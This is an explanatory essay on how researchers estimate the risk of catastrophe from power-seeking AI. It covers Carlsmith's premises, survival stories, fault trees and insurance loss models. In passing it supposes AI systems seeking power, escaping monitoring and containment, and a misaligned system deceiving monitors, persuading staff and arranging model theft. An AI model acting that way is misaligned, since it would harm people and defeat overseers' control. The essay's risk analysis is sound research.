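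Some theorists add a rule for the open cases, such as choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Without the $1 trillion measure, the worst case is an expected loss of $3 trillion, at a 3% risk. With the measure, the expected loss at the same risk is $1.5 trillion, or $2.5 trillion including the measure's cost, so the rule favours adopting it. But this assumes that the measure halves the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions on AI development might instead make disaster more likely. If the measure could raise a 3% risk to 4.5%, for example, the worst case with it would be $5.5 trillion, including its cost, and the same rule would favour doing without it.

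## Estimates calculated from chains of events

Surveys and tournaments usually ask for the probability of a catastrophe in one go. Another method splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates each one separately and multiplies the results, so that a reader who disagrees with the total can see which step is responsible. The multiplication is exact as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps A, B and C,

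P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The hard part is choosing the steps and the numbers.

### Six premises about power-seeking

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely certain AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

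Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each percentage in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and each running product is the chance that the premise in that row and all those above it are true.

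| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
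| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's credences for his six premises gives about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new credences for the premises in his note about the change, but modest increases would have been enough, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five makes the product 12%.

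When six probabilities are multiplied, small changes in the same direction can greatly change the result. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while six at 90% each give 53%. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for his premises. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's figure. But if those three held, they gave the last three only a 0.5% chance, compared with his 25%. Most of that difference comes from the fifth premise. Both sides could imagine AI systems doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage, roughly six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, but the superforecasters thought people would almost certainly stop the damage from growing into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith was unsure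 whether they would.

The groups also disagreed about the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. He lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the superforecasters' answers, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is less proven.

Other reviewers of the original report differed far more. Thorstad's answers multiply to about 0.00002%, or one in five million, partly because they include a 0.1% chance for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%. Splitting the question into steps showed where the two disagreed but did not bring their totals closer together.

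### Multiplying ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite question, which is how humanity could survive. They consider four ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Under alignment, very powerful systems exist, but their goals lead them to leave humanity alone.
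- Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the probability of doom is the product of their chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier ways have failed. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in ten thousand.

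An optimist who gives humanity a 90% chance of survival at each step gets an overall chance of 99.99%, and a pessimist who says 10% gets 34%. The optimist therefore thinks survival about three times as likely, not 6,561 times as Cappelen and colleagues remark. The 6,561 figure is the ratio between the two chances of doom.

These results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years instead of about fifty. The longer period matters most for oversight. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety measures depend on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks build up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. Their definition of destruction is also unusual. It covers a future in which survivors can no longer make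 meaningful choices, but not one in which AI systems rule and people remain fairly free in their private lives, though many people would call that disempowerment.

### How the list steers the answer

Both methods multiply the steps that lead to disaster. They differ in which claims they ask the reader to judge. Suppose that someone gives the same credence to every claim on a list:

| Credence in each claim | Doom, from the six premises | Doom, from the four survival stories |
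|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.01% |

A person who distrusts all detailed claims about the future, and assigns each a 10% probability, would put the risk at one in a million using the first list and about two in three using the second. Safety is the default in the first list unless someone makes a case for danger, and the second list reverses this. Cappelen and colleagues adopt their framing partly because it puts the burden of proof on people who deny the risk. They think stories about survival may be just as speculative as stories about destruction.

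Their method overstates the chance of doom if it leaves out a way to survive. A fifth way with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column. They mention a few candidates, such as several misaligned systems restraining one another, or people merging with their machines. They treat some of these as special cases of alignment or oversight, and suggest a fuller calculation could include a category for other survival stories.

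In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe instead of reaching a state in which one is very unlikely. Under the second framing, reaching safety might require developers to solve alignment, every leading company to use the solution, governments to restrain everyone else, and nobody to steal a dangerous model first. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the probability of reaching safety would be 41%. The risk of disaster would be 59% if failure at any step led to one, but a sceptic would argue that some of these failures are survivable.

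### The many-steps objection

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, according to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Multiplying Silver's original figures for the two remaining stages would have produced an estimate of 25%.

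One surprising winner doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August. The more serious mistake was in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has already won several rounds is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the next round should be higher. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He argues that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

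Carlsmith anticipated the objection. He accepts that forecasters may not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true, that extra premises tend to lower the total, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. He therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. But he argues that a single overall guess has problems too, because it can hide how many things would have to go wrong, and some events do require many steps.

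As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weaker than it looks because he already knew his first answer, was trying to be consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI assigned the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the many-steps problem. Since both estimates used the same three premises, the number of steps explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%.

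There is some evidence that multiplying the probabilities of each step produces lower numbers than asking for the overall probability directly. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Part of the superforecasters' gap could come from multiplying the median for each step. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, which gives a product of 4%, but the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Medians can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, because his figures come from one person. Neither gap shows which number is better, since the direct estimate might be the mistaken one.

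A reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes long chains of events look too safe, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that it also makes long lists of separate routes to disaster look too alarming. If there are thirty independent routes and the true chance of each is 0.1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 3%. Someone who finds 0.1% uncomfortably precise and says 2% for each will get 45%.

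### Correlated steps

Trump's chances at all six stages of the nomination depended on how popular he really was. The steps towards an AI catastrophe may also share a cause. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to release a dangerous system, that system is more likely to do great damage, and people are less likely to regain control.

Suppose that there are two kinds of world and we think each equally likely to be ours. In a dangerous world, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. In a safe world, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true probability that all six happen is

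0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> ≈ 27%,

which is seventeen times as high. The multiplication rule has not failed. The correct numbers to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each remaining step, because every step that happens makes it more likely that we live in the dangerous world. After only one step, a forecaster would have to raise the next probability from 50% to 82%. As *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* observes, people find it hard to change their minds far enough when they are only imagining that the earlier stages have happened.

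Survival stories have the same problem. In these two worlds, four safety measures that each look 50% likely to fail have a 33% chance of all failing, rather than 6%. Cappelen and colleagues define each chance as conditional on the earlier failures, so a reader who assigns 50% to each measure without imagining that the earlier ones have failed will get an answer that is too low.

One step in a chain can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If the measure had failed, a ban would have been more likely, so the chance that all the protections fail together is lower than it would be if they were independent. Similarly, the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise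 might alarm governments into acting, which would make his fifth premise less likely. But the damage would also show that earlier precautions had failed, which is a reason to think the fifth premise more likely, and nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

A forecaster who writes down 40% may consider anything from 10% to 70% plausible. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates tried to keep this uncertainty in the calculation by surveying 42 people interested in AI risk. The six questions adapted Carlsmith's premises to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AI ever causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

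Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people have seen no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The simple mean of the results was about 15%, but roughly half of them were below 3%. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives very small results much more influence, was 1.6%. Bates took 1.6% as the best estimate and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

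A smaller example shows how the averages come apart. Suppose that there are three steps and that, for each, half the respondents say 90% and half say 10%. Picking answers at random gives eight equally likely combinations:

| Answers picked | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 90% | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 | 8.1% |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 | 0.9% |
| Three of 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

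The mean is 12.5%, the median 4.5% and the geometric mean 2.7%. A single low answer makes the product small, so most combinations of answers imply a fairly low risk. Nearly three-quarters of the mean comes from the one combination that implies a high risk.

Both the mean and the median are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose that 600 of an airline's 1,000 new aeroplanes have a 1% chance of crashing on their first flight, the other 400 have a 36% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. The median risk is 1%, which is true of most of the planes. About 150 of the 1,000 will crash, so a passenger boarding one at random faces a risk of 15%, the mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe is in the passenger's position. Bates's results don't support the conclusion that the risk is much lower than most experts think, because the mean stayed close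 to the usual estimates.

The median is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If most of the danger comes from a minority of possible worlds, it would be very valuable to learn whether ours is one of them. Bates found that the most informative question was whether people could contain a system that was trying to disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave such a system a 76% chance of succeeding, while the average for all 42 was 57%. The question is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which he and the superforecasters differed most.

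Mixing answers at random creates another problem, because it combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment. In the example with three steps, suppose that half the respondents give every step 90% and half give every step 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 72.9% for the first group and 0.1% for the second, with a mean of 36.5%. Shuffling the same answers between people lowers the mean to 12.5%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Taking a geometric mean of different people's complete estimates is easier to justify, since it stops a few very high answers from dominating, but it doesn't require shuffling.

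### Fault trees and loss models

Engineers who study accidents often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). Their tree covers systems that become superintelligent by improving themselves, and its branches come from the existing literature. They combined the tree with diagrams of the decisions people could make to lower the risk.

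A tree can include alternatives that a simple chain leaves out. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a system to be misaligned (20%), capable of taking over (50%) and free of human control. It could escape control because monitoring misses something (10%), because staff override a safeguard (5%) or because someone steals the model (5%). If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 19%,

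and the total risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.19, or about 1.9%. A chain that mentioned only monitoring would give 1%. The tree also shows what would help most. Halving the failures of monitoring lowers the total to about 1.4%, whereas halving the chance of theft lowers it only to about 1.7%.

Fault trees work well for machinery because engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail. Even then, they can go wrong when one cause disables several safeguards, as in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. I made up the probabilities in my example tree for AI. A skilful, misaligned system might also be a single cause of several failures, since it could deceive the monitors, persuade the staff and arrange the theft.

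Insurers use a different kind of model, which separates how often disasters happen from how much each one costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with its simplest form. If *N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t* and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the loss from event number *i*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>.

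Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss is independent of the others. With one event every five years and an average loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year.

The average loss is a poor guide to the worst cases. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the simplest one Carpenter and colleagues consider, an event with an average loss of $10 billion has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of costing over $100 billion. If instead every event costs at least $5 billion, and the chance of exceeding any larger amount is inversely proportional to the square of that amount, the average is still $10 billion but the chance of a loss over $100 billion is 1 in 400. A few years of small incidents could not show which distribution was right, although the second makes a loss that large about 55 times as likely.

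Carpenter and colleagues think that AI poses an even more basic difficulty, because nobody can list the events an insurer would assign probabilities to. A regulator assessing a new drug knows what liver damage looks like, but some AI disasters may be ones nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. They borrow the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to price an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

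Keeping the two groups apart makes sense, since people who have written a vivid story may find it too believable. But the Atlanta example also shows the method's limits. Insurers can estimate the damage there because they know what the buildings are worth and how many people work in them, but they have much less evidence for estimating the chance of such an attack. For permanent disempowerment, they couldn't estimate even the damage, because nobody could express that loss as an insurance claim.

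### Which inputs have data

Some numbers in these models rest on much better evidence than others.

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether people can build very capable systems, and want to | Measured abilities, investment and sales |
| How often a system misbehaves | Test rates, for situations that resemble the tests |
| How often misbehaviour causes large losses | A few incidents, and records of other kinds of disaster |
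| Whether large losses grow into permanent disempowerment | No cases |
| How strongly the steps depend on one another | No direct measurements |
| Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe | A moral question |

The premises with the best data have the least effect on the disagreement. AI systems now do original mathematics, and companies compete to sell agents that work for hours by themselves, so Carlsmith's first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. If both were certain and the other four credences stayed the same, his estimate would rise from 5% to about 10%, while the superforecasters' product would rise from 0.2% to only 0.3%. Five years of progress could therefore double his estimate without bringing the two sides much closer, whereas better evidence about containment could narrow the gap.

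### When the calculation itself is wrong

Every result so far assumes that the model behind it is sound. Bostrom's example of a flawed analysis corrected for the chance that it is not, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

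A risk report normally gives only the first of these probabilities, P(X | A). Bostrom's example combined a reported risk of one in a million with a 1% chance of a flaw and a 0.1% risk if there was one. If that last figure is 5% instead, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the reported figure instead of eleven times.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues divide the possible faults into a wrong theory, a model that applies the theory badly, and a mistake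 in the calculation. Multiplying six percentages is easy to check, so the likely faults in estimates of AI risk are in the theory and the model. Instrumental convergence might be a poor guide to how trained systems behave, or the six premises might omit the way a catastrophe would actually happen.

The correction changes a moderate estimate much less if the chance of a flaw is small. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, a 5% estimate doesn't change. But few people would be 99% sure that Carlsmith's premises describe the problem correctly. With a 30% chance of a flaw, his original 5% becomes 3.8% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 9.5% if it is 20%. Soares's 77% falls to 55% with the same chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one.

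For very low estimates such as Thorstad's one in five million, the total depends almost entirely on the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example above, replacing the 5% with one in 100,000 lowers the total from one in 2,000 to just over one in a million, close to the reported figure. This risk can't come from a model, because it is the probability someone would give after setting the model aside. A sceptic and a worried expert could therefore agree on the formula and the chance of a flaw, but still disagree almost as much as before.

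A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two independent arguments each yield a risk estimate of one in a million and each have a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is about six in a million. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI, because Carlsmith, his reviewers and Bates's respondents all used versions of the same six premises.
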